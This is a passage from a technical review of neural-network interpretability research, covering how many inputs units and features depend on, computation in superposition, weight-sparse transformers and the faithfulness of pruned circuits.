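| 0.90 | 137 | 0.83 |
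| 0.80 (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 0.70 | 27 | 0.58 |

The same computation can therefore appear to involve 27 nodes or 236. Later studies have made similar choices. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) keeps the features that account for 80% of the effect on the output and the edges that account for 95%. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) typically starts with 600 to 5,000 features, cuts them to 200–700, and groups those into 30 to 50 named clusters.

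Even without pruning, the error terms leave a substantial part of the computation unexplained. In one example with the largest transcoder for the 18-layer model, completeness was 0.80, but only 61% of the influence on the output could be traced back to the prompt's tokens. The other 39% started in error nodes. With ordinary per-layer transcoders, completeness was almost the same, but the traceable share fell to 37%. Error nodes have no inputs in the graph, so a feature that receives much of its value from them may depend on many more neurons than the graph shows.

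The cross-layer design also shortens the computation. For an analogy between countries and capitals, per-layer transcoders produced a chain of seven Copenhagen features, each activating the next, while the cross-layer version replaced them with features in the first layer. This is easier to read, but Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that it may hide steps the model takes. They checked their graphs by changing features and comparing the effects with those in the original model. One layer later, the directions of the effects agreed fairly well, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 is perfect agreement), but the discrepancies grew over further layers.

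### Does the sparsity belong to the network?

All these tools are designed to find sparsity, so finding it does not show that the network is sparse. One control is to apply the same tool to a network with random weights. Farnik and colleagues found that derivatives between features were much sparser in trained Pythia models than in copies with re-initialised weights. The limit of 32 active features was the same for both, so it cannot explain the difference. The penalty also increased sparsity much more in the trained models. Even without the penalty, standard autoencoders gave somewhat sparser derivatives in trained models.

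This is good evidence that training produces some structure of this kind, although random weights may also change the typical size of the derivatives, which affects any count of derivatives above a fixed threshold. It is harder to say how sparse the connections are, because their sparsity varied with the strength of the penalty.

Another control is to compare learned features with the model's own neurons. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) examined 13 published transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models and found that many features are close copies of single neurons, with nearly the same input and output directions. In the late layers of Gemma 3 models, these copies produced 58% of all feature activations at one billion parameters and 83% at 27 billion, although they made up a much smaller share of the features. The copies were far less common in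 early layers.

The other features were less reliable. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained pairs of transcoders on one layer of Gemma 3 4B that differed only in their random starting weights. With 32,000 features, about 9,800 had a close match in the second run, and 7,600 of these were copies of neurons. With a million features, only 22,000 had a match. The layer has 20,480 neurons if positive and negative activations are counted separately, so the thirtyfold larger dictionary produced few more stable features than there were neurons. Features that appear in only one run are a poor basis for counting a unit's inputs.

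Their most direct evidence about which inputs matter is a comparison of Jacobians, in which a transcoder's derivatives for a typical late layer had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with those of the MLP it replaced. The features that copied neurons gave the same similarity by themselves, while the remaining features reached only about 0.05. A transcoder can therefore predict a layer's output fairly well and still misrepresent how that output depends on its inputs. An attribution graph built on such a transcoder may show a feature depending on a few inputs that differ from those the MLP uses.

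Neurons performed well even without a learned dictionary. Shabalin and Piotrowski kept only the most active neurons in each MLP, typically about 50, and trained a linear map to correct the layer's output. This changed the model's predictions less than replacing the MLPs with transcoders did, although it reconstructed the MLP outputs less accurately. Without the linear map, neurons did worse than transcoders by every measure, as Ameisen and colleagues had also found. The combined effect of the less active neurons therefore matters, but a correction based on the most active ones can largely make up for removing them.

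If 50 neurons per layer are enough, a neuron 20 layers up in Gemma 3 4B has about 1,000 strongly active neurons below it at its own token position, out of about 200,000. The network is then locally sparse in its own units, but 1,000 is still far more than the handful of inputs in a typical circuit diagram.

However, learned features are not just an artefact. In Shabalin and Piotrowski's test with 1,500 two-word phrases, the chosen transcoder feature responded most strongly to the right phrase 76% of the time, while neurons almost never did. When Gemma 3 4B translated the Russian word for "red", it used three neurons that also respond to unrelated things. Transcoder features combined two to four neurons into a cleaner signal for the colour. Shabalin and Piotrowski are unsure whether the model itself uses such combinations as units.

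### Connections across all prompts

Each attribution graph describes one prompt, so it cannot give a global input count. Ameisen and colleagues also examined the fixed weights between features, which apply to every prompt. The raw weights are often hard to interpret because many connect features that do not normally work together. The connections made more sense when the researchers kept only features active on at least 10 of 10,000 two-digit addition problems. Their 18-layer model has 2,931 features prominent on such problems, so even this narrow task involves many more features than one attribution graph contains.

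Farnik and colleagues counted how often each pair of input and output features was active together in 10,000 web documents, which allows a rough estimate of the global count for one layer. In the 410-million-parameter model, the average pair appeared 119 times and the median pair six times. Each token has 1,024 active pairs, so the number of distinct pairs was about 8.6 times the number of tokens (1,024 / 119). If the documents contained a million tokens in total and all 65,536 output features were in use, the average output feature was active together with about 130 different input features. With four million tokens, the number would be about 525, compared with the local limit of 32.

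Most of these inputs had little effect. The size of the derivative, averaged first over each pair's appearances and then over all pairs, was only 0.0019, so at most 19% of pairs can have averaged 0.01 or more. That is at most about 25 such inputs per output feature in the smaller sample and 100 in the larger one. But half of the pairs appeared no more than six times, so a larger sample would probably add many more.

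## Why neurons may need many inputs even when features need few

Connections between neurons can be dense even when the derivatives between learned features are sparse. A layer can compute a very large number of functions that each depend on two features, using neurons that each depend on hundreds. Researchers call this "computation in superposition" when the layer computes more functions than it has neurons. In this section, the inputs are features of the text that a layer receives, directly or through the neurons that represent them.

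### A shared pool of neurons

Suppose a layer receives 1,000 features, each either on (1) or off (0), and later layers may need a signal for whether any particular two are on together, such as "the text is in French" and "the text is about cooking". The obvious design gives each pair its own neuron, which computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 1)$. Each neuron then has only two inputs, but there are 499,500 pairs, so the layer needs that many neurons.

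A much smaller layer of 10,000 neurons can do the same job. Connect each neuron to a random tenth of the features, with a weight of 1 for each and a constant of $-1$:

$$y = \mathrm{ReLU}(\text{number of active features it reads} - 1).$$

Each neuron takes about 100 features as input and outputs zero unless at least two of them are on. For any pair of features, about 100 neurons take both as input. A later layer can recover the AND of the pair by averaging those neurons' outputs.

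If French and cooking are on and everything else is off, each neuron in their pool outputs $2 - 1 = 1$, so the average is 1, which is correct. If only French is on, they all output 0. Now suppose cooking is off, but French and a third feature, "mentions a date", are on. About ten of the 100 neurons also read the date feature. Two of their features are on, so they output 1, and the average is about 0.1 when it should be 0.

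A threshold at 1/2 removes this error. Some pools overlap more than others by chance, but even the worst of the roughly 500 million combinations of a pair and a third feature gives an average of only about 1/3. The threshold starts to fail when more features are on, because each one adds about 0.1 to the average for a pair with one active member. The table gives results for a threshold at 1/2, calculated with normal approximations.

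| Features on at once | Pairs that are truly on | Pairs wrongly reported as on |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | 0 |
| 4 | 6 | about 1 |
| 5 | 10 | about 240 |
| 6 | 15 | about 2,800 |

The layer detects every true pair, since extra features can only raise the average. But with six features on, false positives outnumber true positives by almost 200 to one. Connecting each neuron to fewer features would reduce the interference but also shrink the pools, making the averages noisier.

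Each AND here depends on two features, while each neuron depends on about 100 features and takes part in about 5,000 ANDs.

### How many neurons the theory requires

*Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) constructs a layer that represents all pairwise ANDs of $m$ features. Here, a layer represents a yes-or-no function with error $\varepsilon$ if some weighted sum of its activations is within $\varepsilon$ of the function's value on every permitted input. If the number of active features is fixed, on the order of $\log^8 m/\varepsilon^2$ neurons are enough. Each neuron connects to each feature with probability $\log^2 m/\sqrt n$, where $n$ is the number of neurons in the layer. At the stated width, a neuron therefore reads on the order of $\varepsilon m/\log^2 m$ features, a number that grows almost in proportion to $m$.

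The savings appear only for very large $m$. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, calculate that $\log_2^8$ of one million is about $2.5 \times 10^{10}$. For an error of 0.1, the formula multiplies this by 100. If the hidden constant is 1, the result is 2.5 trillion neurons, five times as many as one neuron for each of the 500 billion pairs. The proof is wasteful, however, and the example above shows that far smaller pools can work.

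That result assumes each feature has its own input. If the features are in superposition, as overlapping directions, the layer must first separate them, and the required width rises to about $\sqrt m/\varepsilon^2$, ignoring logarithms. Errors would build up over many layers, so Hänni and colleagues alternate the AND layers with layers that clean up the representation. Ignoring logarithms again, a network of width $m^{2/3}s^2$ can then emulate, on nearly all inputs, a circuit with $m$ gates per layer, at most $s$ of which are on at once. (Their abstract also gives $m^{2/3}$ for the single layer of pairwise ANDs, but their theorem for that case gives $\sqrt m$.) For a million features, $m^{2/3}$ is 10,000. Shi and colleagues caution that the argument for deep circuits is only a proof sketch with draft supporting material.

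Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, consider a network that must compute a chosen list of $m'$ ANDs instead of every possible pair. Both its inputs and its outputs are in superposition, and the answers must be exact whenever at most two features are on. They construct such a network with a constant number of layers, $O(\sqrt{m'}\log m')$ neurons and $O(m'\log^2 m')$ parameters. Ignoring the constants, the number of parameters per neuron is

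$$\frac{m'\log^2 m'}{\sqrt{m'}\,\log m'} = \sqrt{m'}\,\log m'.$$

For a million ANDs, with logarithms to base 2, this is 20,000 neurons with 20,000 parameters each, even though each output depends on only two features.

Their simplest case assumes that each feature appears in only one AND. Each output gets its own random set of neurons, called an output channel, which receives the signals from both of its features. With the numbers above, a channel has about 20 neurons and each neuron belongs to about 1,000 channels, so each neuron responds to about 2,000 features. Because those features arrive in superposition, the neuron needs input from most of the 20,000 neurons in the previous layer.

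The lower bound comes from counting. There are about $2^{39{,}000{,}000}$ ordered lists of a million different pairs from a million features. If the weights alone determine which list a network computes, they must have at least that many possible settings. This requires about 39 million bits, or about 1,940 for each of 20,000 neurons. Each connection holds about 30 bits, with 16 in its weight and about 14 in the choice of which of the 20,000 neurons it connects to, so an average neuron needs at least 65 connections.

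A network with one neuron per AND satisfies the same bound with two inputs per neuron, because specifying a pair of features takes 39 bits and there are a million neurons. So neurons can have few inputs if there are enough neurons, but the bound forces the average number of inputs to rise as the number of neurons falls.

Adler and Shavit show that a bound of the same order, $m'\log m'$ bits, holds even if the network may be wrong on a fixed fraction, below half, of a specified set of inputs. For a fixed number of layers of equal width and a fixed number of bits per parameter, they conclude that $n$ neurons can compute at most on the order of $n^2/\log n$ features. Representing features takes far fewer neurons, since $n$ neurons can represent exponentially many features if few are on at once.

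These limits apply to a network design that must be able to compute any list in the family. Shi and colleagues point out that one particular function may need far fewer resources. The all-pairs task is one such function, so Hänni and colleagues can compute it with fewer neurons than Adler and Shavit's bound would suggest.

The network size required by Adler and Shavit's construction also rises steeply with the number of active features. Allowing $v$ active features multiplies the size by about $v\,2^v\log m$, so going from two to ten raises it by a factor of about 1,280.

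### The dense solution that training finds

A construction shows that suitable weights exist, but training may find different ones. In *Compressed Computation*, Newgas (2025) trained a layer of ReLU neurons to compute all 4,950 pairwise ANDs of 100 features, typically with 1,000 neurons and exactly three features on at once. A second set of trained weights mapped the neurons' outputs to the answers.

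Each trained neuron took input from all 100 features rather than a small random subset, and its weights had roughly two values, such as 0.1 for three quarters of the features and $-0.25$ for the rest. For any pair of features, the neurons therefore fall into four groups according to the signs of their weights on the two features. The table uses these weights and a constant of 0.05, and leaves out all other features. The last column adds the outputs of the ++ and −− groups, subtracts those of the other two, and multiplies the result by four.

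| Features on | Weights ++ | Weights +− | Weights −+ | Weights −− | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 |
| First only | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Second only | 0.15 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| Both | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

About 56% of the neurons are in the ++ group, 19% are in each mixed group, and 6% are in the −− group. The readout averages each group and then combines the averages, so every neuron contributes to every AND. With different readout weights, the same four groups can produce any other function of the two features, such as "exactly one is on".

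Other active features shift each neuron's sum up or down. If only the first feature of a pair is on, these shifts cancel on average. The ++ and +− groups have the same weight on the first feature, so other features affect both groups equally, and the readout subtracts one from the other. The −+ and −− groups cancel in the same way. In the shared pools, by contrast, interference always pushes the average up. The dense circuit still has random errors because each group has a limited number of neurons. With 1,000 neurons and three active features, a typical error is about 0.06 if one feature of the pair is on and 0.12 if neither is.

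Newgas argues that the dense circuit is more accurate than the sparse construction when the number of active features grows more slowly than $\sqrt n/\log^2 m$, where $n$ is the number of neurons. The argument relies on several unproven approximations and ignores constants. In his experiment, that expression is about 1.5 (with natural logarithms) while three features are on, so the formula does not explain why training produced the dense circuit. The argument also compares only the random variation, leaving out the upward push in the sparse pools. A direct calculation that includes this push, and gives equal weight to pairs with neither, one or both features on, supports his conclusion, with a typical error of about 0.08 for the dense circuit and 0.15 for shared pools at the best density.

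Weight decay, a penalty on large weights that Newgas used in training, also favours spreading a computation over many neurons. The network stayed dense even when it had enough neurons to give each AND its own. But when ten or more features were on at once, training became more likely to produce poorer solutions, such as predicting 0.4 times the number of active features in the pair.

These neurons have many inputs by the measures used for single neurons. It takes 77 of the 100 features to account for 90% of a neuron's squared weight. But only three inputs are on at any one time.

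Three aspects of the experiment limit what it implies about large language models. Every pair of features mattered equally, whereas a language model presumably needs only a small share of possible feature combinations. The features also arrived separately instead of in superposition, and the readout had about ten million weights, far more than the 100,000 in the layer being studied.

The first layer may not have needed to learn much either. Newgas got a similar pattern of readout weights when he froze that layer at random values, and the two-valued weights improved the loss only by a constant factor. This agrees with a theorem by Hänni and colleagues that a sufficiently wide layer with random weights almost always represents all pairwise ANDs of its inputs.

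### When training produces sparser codes

A related experiment shows how much the number of inputs depends on the training objective. In *Compressed Computation under $L^4$ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) trained 50 neurons to compute the ReLU of each of 100 features, with an average of two features active at once. When trained on the usual squared error, the network computed half of the features perfectly and ignored the rest. When trained on the fourth power of the error, which penalizes large mistakes more, it computed all 100 about equally well.

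In the second network, each feature used five to seven neurons and each neuron served 10 to 12 features. Those features had weights of about 0.34, and the others about $-0.02$. Each neuron therefore took input from all 100 features, but about 11 of them accounted for 97% of its squared weight. The researchers tested whether the choice of neurons identifies a feature by copying one feature's activations onto another feature's neurons. The output switched to the second feature in every pair they tested.

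The network returned only about 81% of the correct value for an active feature. Shrinking the outputs this way reduces interference with inactive features.

Good performance alone would not have shown that the neurons were shared. An earlier version of this toy model also did better than a network that handles half the features perfectly and ignores the rest, but *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* traced the improvement to an unintended mixing of the inputs in the training targets. When the researchers removed the mixing, the improvement disappeared.

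Micah Adler, Dan Alistarh and Nir Shavit tried to work out a trained network's logic from the signs of its weights, an approach they call combinatorial interpretability. According to Shi and colleagues, the trio's 2025 study trained two-layer networks on formulas made of pairwise ANDs and found output channels like those in Adler and Shavit's construction. Both features of an AND need positive weights to the neurons in its channel. If unrelated features have positive weights to half of the neurons at random, two of them have about a one-in-a-million chance of both having positive weights to a given ten neurons. A researcher can therefore use the signs to identify the two features an output depends on, even though each neuron in the channel also receives input from features used by other outputs.

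Adler and Shavit's theory suggests why these networks formed channels while Newgas's did not. Their construction gives outputs their own channels when each feature appears in at most $m'^{1/4}$ outputs, and gives each feature a reusable code when it appears in more. In Newgas's task, every feature appears in 99 of the 4,950 ANDs, far above the limit of about eight. Adler and Shavit believe that most real cases fall below the limit, but they give no measurements of how many later features each feature in a language model affects.

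### Why neither count settles the other

Neurons can therefore have many inputs even when features have few. This could explain why feature derivatives are sparse in Jacobian sparse autoencoders, yet pruning can remove only a modest number of connections without retraining. Neither result shows that a language model shares neurons in this way.

A feature can also depend on many inputs even when each neuron depends on few. If a feature is a sum of 100 neurons that each depend on five other features, it may depend on as many as 500 features. So a network with very few inputs per neuron can still contain features that are hard to describe.

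Ablation can mislead for the same reason. Removing one neuron from the pool for French and cooking, without adjusting the readout, lowers the readout's value from 1 to 0.99. Someone who tested the neurons one at a time would conclude that none of them matters, but removing the whole pool would eliminate the AND of French and cooking and disturb thousands of other ANDs.

Anyone counting a unit's inputs in terms of features also has to show that the network uses those features. A linear probe (a weighted sum of activations fitted to detect some property) can find the AND of two features, which has two inputs by definition, even in a layer with random weights. Hänni and colleagues therefore warn that detecting a feature, or even finding a direction that explains much of the variance, may be weak evidence that later layers use it.

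## Networks trained so that each unit has few inputs

Researchers use the methods so far after training, to find which inputs matter to a unit. They can instead forbid most connections during training, so that every unit has few direct inputs. In November 2025, Gao and colleagues did this with small language models trained on Python code. In their sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero. Their employer, OpenAI, says the aim is for each neuron to have "a few dozen connections".

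### Training with most weights at zero

After every training step, the procedure keeps the largest entries in each weight matrix and sets the rest to zero. It does the same to the biases and token embeddings. The model starts dense, and the number of non-zero weights allowed falls steadily over the first half of training. A weight set to zero still receives gradients, so it can become non-zero again if an update makes it large enough to displace another.

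Sparse weights also make it clearer what counts as an input. Rotating the residual stream, which is harmless in an ordinary transformer, would fill sparse matrices with non-zero entries. Sparse training therefore ties the model to one set of coordinates, which Gao and colleagues call channels.

As with pruned models, a neuron that reads few channels can still depend on many earlier neurons. Suppose a neuron reads 12 of 2,048 channels, and every earlier neuron writes to 12 channels chosen at random. About 7% of the earlier neurons, or about 560 in a layer of 8,192, would then write to at least one channel that the neuron reads.

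One part of the model stays dense. It is a table that adds a number to each output score based on the most recent token, so the sparse weights don't have to store common pairs of tokens. Every output score can therefore depend directly on that token, however sparse the rest of the model is.

### Smaller circuits at a high price

Gao and colleagues wrote 20 tasks in which the model chooses between two continuations of a piece of code. In one task, it must choose `.add` after a variable's name if the variable is a set and `+=` if it is a string.

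To find the circuit for a task, the researchers give every node an on/off switch and train the switches to reduce both the loss on the task and the number of nodes left on. A node is a neuron, an attention channel, or a point where a layer reads from or writes to a residual channel. An edge is a non-zero weight between two nodes. Each switch keeps the same setting across all prompts and token positions, and a node that is off is fixed at its average activation over the pretraining data.

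The pruned model must reach a task loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a typical probability of 86% for the correct answer. For each combination of model and task, Gao and colleagues run the pruning 256 times with different settings. They also rescale and shift the pruned model's output scores, and say it is unclear whether this is justified in general.

At any given task loss, circuits in the sparse model had about one-sixteenth as many edges as those in a dense model with the same pretraining loss. Removing only the circuit from the sparse model sharply reduced the model's performance on the task.

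Removing more weights from a model of fixed total size makes its circuits smaller but makes it worse at predicting code. A larger model with the same number of non-zero weights has smaller circuits and predicts code better, since each neuron or channel has fewer connections. Gao and colleagues have not managed to scale beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights while keeping the circuits interpretable.

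Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, partly because of hardware. An Nvidia H100 chip does about 989 trillion operations per second when it multiplies dense blocks of numbers and about 60 trillion otherwise, and scattered non-zero weights don't form dense blocks. The researchers think sparse models are unlikely ever to be as efficient as dense ones, so they do not expect to train frontier models this way.

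Units with fewer connections were not closer to Boolean functions. When Gao and colleagues replaced every activation in a circuit with one of two values, the circuits still worked for many tasks, but performance generally held up better in models with more non-zero weights. Some nodes carry information in the size of their activation. One node, for example, takes three values, for text outside a list, inside a list and inside a nested list.

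### Closing a quotation mark

The clearest circuit, described in the first section, closes a Python string with the matching quotation mark. It has 12 nodes and 9 edges.

In the first MLP layer, one neuron detects an opening quotation mark of either kind, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first neuron's output as a key, which determines where the head attends, and the second's as a value, which is what it copies. At the end of the string, the head attends to the opening mark and copies its type, which raises the score of the matching closing mark.

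The four main components are the two neurons, one channel for queries and keys, and one for values. They have 41 edges in total, and this circuit uses nine of them. The other 32 may matter in other kinds of code, but understanding these components in every context would still mean examining only 41 weights. Gao and colleagues found that some, but not all, of the nodes have the same meaning throughout the pretraining data.

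The number of tokens involved is harder to limit. In any one string, the answer depends only on the type of one opening mark, which can be almost anywhere in the text. As with the address function, the local count is small, but the global count grows with the number of possible positions.

### Counting brackets

Another circuit determines whether a list should end with `]` or `]]`. After some simplification by hand, it has only 7 nodes and 4 edges.

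An opening bracket writes to three residual channels, and one value channel in an attention head adds them up. The head attends about equally to every token so far, so its output is the average of this signal over the context. A second head applies a threshold to this average, raising the score of `]]` if the average is high enough.

The value channel has three direct inputs, but the average depends on every token in the context, up to 256 of them, because attention applies the same few weights at every position. Like the normalised sum, the average changes only slightly when a single token changes, and no small group of tokens determines it.

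This design also makes some of the model's failures predictable. Two opening brackets among 20 tokens give an average of 0.1, and one gives 0.05. Two brackets among 80 tokens give 0.025, which is less than one bracket gives among 20. The model should therefore treat a long nested list as flat, and Gao and colleagues confirmed that the unpruned model often fails to write `]]` after such a list. They also made it write `]]` after a flat list by putting unmatched opening brackets in an earlier comment.

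The four edges are a small part of these units' connections. The circuit's six channels have 283 edges in total, and another 11 attention channels and 48 neurons, which Gao and colleagues left out as redundant, have 1,217 more. The researchers think this circuit would be hard to trace for someone who didn't already know the task.

Leaving out the redundant parts also meant rescaling two activations to compensate. In one case, a later layer seemed only to amplify the signal for list depth. Replacing its contribution with a multiple of the earlier signal raised the loss on ordinary code by 0.0007 per token, compared with 0.004 for removing the contribution, so the simplification is a good approximation but not exact. The researchers chose these circuits by hand because they looked simple, so other tasks probably have messier ones.

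### Does pruning find the circuit that the model uses?

A small circuit that performs a task may still work differently from the full model. *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, a February 2026 post from the Anthropic Fellows Program, tests this possibility. Its author trained weight-sparse models on simple stories and pruned them to find circuits for three language tasks. On two tasks, the sparse models had smaller circuits than a dense model, as Gao and colleagues had found. On the third, only two of the sparse models had smaller circuits, and by a smaller margin.

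One task was to continue a sentence with "he" or "she" to match a name. A nonsensical version changed the correct answers to "is" for male names and "when" for female names. Pruning still found a circuit for this version that was right more than 95% of the time, using about 30 nodes, compared with about 10 for the real task.

This is less surprising given how large the search is. The circuit only has to sort ten names into two groups. A model with 10,000 nodes would have more than $10^{87}$ sets of 30 nodes, and some of them may give the right answers by accident. The real task did need fewer nodes, so circuit size is still somewhat informative, but a small circuit alone is weak evidence that the model contains that mechanism.

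Pruning also changed what individual nodes did. One node was active on male names in the full model but on female names, with the opposite sign, in the pruned model. In the pronoun task, an attention head in the full model attended strongly to the name. The pruned circuit contained none of the nodes that direct this attention, so the head attended equally to all tokens. The circuit still worked because its value nodes responded almost only to names.

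The most direct evidence comes from a task with two names, such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", where the correct continuation is "him". In the prompts used for pruning, the two people always had opposite genders, so a circuit could get the same answers by matching the pronoun to the first name or by choosing the opposite gender to the second. When both people had the same gender, the full model was right 81% of the time, so it cannot have relied mainly on the second rule. Of 100 pruning runs with different random starts, 77 reached the target loss. Many of those 77 circuits gave the correct pronoun a probability close to zero when the genders matched.

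Normalisation, which divides activations by their overall size, may be one reason the circuits can be so small. Suppose that 50 nodes each contribute a little to the correct answer and pruning keeps five of them. The total activation shrinks, so normalisation divides by a smaller number and magnifies the five remaining contributions. Freezing the divisors at their values in the full model made the circuits needed to reach the same loss much larger. It also made one model's circuits generalise more like the full model, but made a smaller model's circuits generalise less like theirs.

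In these experiments, the author replaced removed activations with zero, whereas Gao and colleagues had replaced them with the mean. The author chose zero because it usually gave smaller circuits, but later wrote that the mean may have given more faithful ones, although the pronoun circuit would then have had about 100 nodes. The results therefore show that this kind of pruning can mislead, but not how often it misled Gao and colleagues.

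The author also limits the criticism to pruning. Sparse training might still produce simpler models, and the author recommends checking whether their circuits remain smaller once researchers have a better test of faithfulness. Gao and colleagues had already said that freezing nodes at their mean is an imperfect test. A stricter test would replace each supposedly irrelevant activation with values from other texts, but it was much harder to pass in their early experiments.

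One researcher responded to the post by proposing a different remedy, removing random subsets of the nodes outside the circuit instead of all of them at once. Suppose two of those nodes contribute $+5$ and $-5$ to an output. Removing both changes nothing, so they appear irrelevant in the usual test, but removing only one shifts the output by 5. An adversary could also choose the subsets that do the most damage. The researcher suggested making the adversary use the same subset for every input in a batch, since it could otherwise break even a faithful circuit by exploiting noise in individual inputs.

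*The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable* tests one weight at a time instead of searching for circuits. An automated system removes a weight, records which texts the model's predictions change on, and writes a short description of when that weight matters. The weight counts as interpretable only if the description also works on new text. In two sparse models, 17–35% of non-zero weights are interpretable, compared with 5–9% in two dense ones. This supports the claim that sparse training makes models more interpretable, and the evidence covers the full training distribution instead of one task. However, most non-zero weights in the sparse models still fail the test.

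Less extreme sparsity may not be enough to isolate the circuits a task depends on. In *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a version of GPT-2 Small with about 68% of its weights at zero. On two of four tasks, removing the circuits they found barely reduced the model's score or improved it, so those circuits were not necessary for the task. This is not a close replication of the work of Gao and colleagues, because the model's share of non-zero weights was about 300 times that of their sparsest models and its training did not limit the number of non-zero activations.

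### Gates with exactly two inputs

For tasks with yes-or-no inputs, one can go further and guarantee that every unit is simple. *Certifiable Boolean Reasoning Is Universal* (Li, Kratsios and colleagues, 2026) builds networks from gates with exactly two inputs. Two yes-or-no inputs have four possible combinations, so a four-row table describes each gate completely, and there are only 16 possible Boolean functions for a gate to compute. Training adjusts the probabilities of choosing each gate's function and its two inputs, and any network drawn from those probabilities is a valid circuit.

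Li and colleagues prove that such networks can compute every Boolean function. If the function depends on at most about $\log B$ of its $B$ inputs, the number of trainable parameters needs to grow only in proportion to $B$.

However, a function built from two-input gates can still be complicated. A gate in the tenth layer can depend on up to $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ network inputs, and most functions need many gates. Describing a circuit with $g$ gates takes about $4 + 2\log_2(g+B)$ bits per gate, to specify the gate's type and the sources of its two inputs. There are $2^{1{,}048{,}576}$ Boolean functions of 20 inputs, so most of them need more than 30,000 gates. Even though each gate is easy to read, a person would have to understand how 30,000 of them work together.

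In Li and colleagues' experiments, ordinary networks completed truth tables about as accurately as the gate networks, but few of their hidden units took only two values (about 10% according to the abstract, though the introduction implies about 20%). They say this casts doubt on the ordinary networks' ability to reason, but that doesn't follow, because a unit can take more than two values and still help compute a Boolean function correctly. For example, a ReLU neuron that adds up three yes-or-no inputs can take four values, and a later unit can use the exact total to compute the function.

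*Certifiably Interpretable Training of ReLU-MLPs for Boolean Tasks with Guaranteed Truth-Table Generalization* (Ghoukasian and Kratsios, 2026) builds a network in stages. The first stage estimates the influence of every input, selects at most $K$ of the most influential, and finds a compact logical rule for them. The next stage does the same for the cases that the first got wrong, and may select different inputs. The stages are combined with exclusive or, so each later stage reverses the answer wherever it detects an error. The rules are then converted exactly into a network of ReLU neurons. With $K = 10$ and ten stages, the network could depend on up to 100 inputs, although no stage uses more than ten.

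Their main guarantee covers only functions that already depend on few inputs (juntas), which is narrower than this design suggests. It assumes that the error left before each stage depends on only a few inputs, and before the first stage that error is the whole function. A separate result allows for stages that leave some error.

Estimating influence from ordinary data is also difficult because the procedure needs pairs of training examples that differ in a single bit. A random sample of 2,500 examples with 20 bits contains, on average, about three such pairs for each bit. With 40 bits there are practically none, and even ten million examples would give only about 45 pairs per bit. Ghoukasian and Kratsios prove their result on estimating influence assuming the pairs are supplied directly. In their experiments on random juntas, the method beat ordinary networks of matching size in several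 cases with little data, but lost in others.

### What carries over to ordinary networks

A sparse model is a different network from a dense one, even if both predict text equally well. To connect them, Gao and colleagues train a sparse model alongside an existing dense model, with bridges between the two. Before every attention and MLP layer, one part of the bridge converts the dense model's activations into the sparse model's, and another does the reverse. The training loss penalizes inaccurate conversions, as well as differences from the dense model's predictions when a computation starts in one model and finishes in the other.

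The researchers tested the bridges on a dense model with four layers. In the sparse model, they found a channel that represents the type of an opening quotation mark. They calculated how the channel would have to change for a double mark to look like a single one, and translated that change into the dense model. This change steeply raised the dense model's probability of closing the string with a single mark. A second test, on whether a line of code should end with a colon or a line break, showed a weaker effect in the expected direction.

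These results show that a channel in the sparse model can correspond to a direction in the dense model that affects its output, but not that the dense model computes that direction from few inputs. Many networks that can close quotation marks would have a direction for the type of mark, however many neurons produced it. Gao and colleagues call the work preliminary.

Yan and colleagues start from the dense model's own weights instead. They approximate each weight matrix as the product of two sparse matrices and treat the values computed between the two as units. When they replaced all 48 attention and MLP matrices in GPT-2 Small, the loss was 3.90. Training the non-zero values further reduced it to 3.44, using less than 1% as much data as their sparse-trained model, which reached 3.45. But this training changed the weights, so circuits in the final version may differ from those in the original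 model.

*Sparse Transformer* (Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina, 2026) limits activations instead of weights. Its five-layer model of children's stories has 8,192 neurons per layer, but only eight may be active at each token. Each neuron can still take input from all 256 residual channels. For 14 of 15 prompts, at most 50 neurons were enough to give the predicted word at least 95% of its original probability, and the median was 12.

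Korznikov and colleagues then trained a dense layer to imitate one of these sparse layers. Each neuron in the dense layer mixed about 150 of the sparse neurons. This agrees with the theory that neurons can have complicated inputs because each carries out part of the computation of many simpler units. However, the researchers had designed the imitated layer to be sparse, so the experiment cannot show that ordinary layers have such a simple description.

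Sparse models can still suggest experiments to try on dense ones. Gao and colleagues found that long lists also mislead dense models of similar ability, as expected from the bracket-counting circuit. This is some evidence that the dense models also average over the context, although a different mechanism could cause the same failure. The sparse and dense models also make poor predictions on mostly the same tokens, but that could be because some tokens are harder to predict than others.

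The number of connections is the property least likely to carry over to ordinarily trained networks, because the training procedure sets it. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026) reports that pruning a vision transformer makes its weights more modular but does not make its computation more modular. Gao and colleagues compared a dense model and a sparse model that predicted code equally well, and the dense model's circuits were about 16 times larger. Small circuits were therefore possible at that level of performance, but ordinary training did not produce them.
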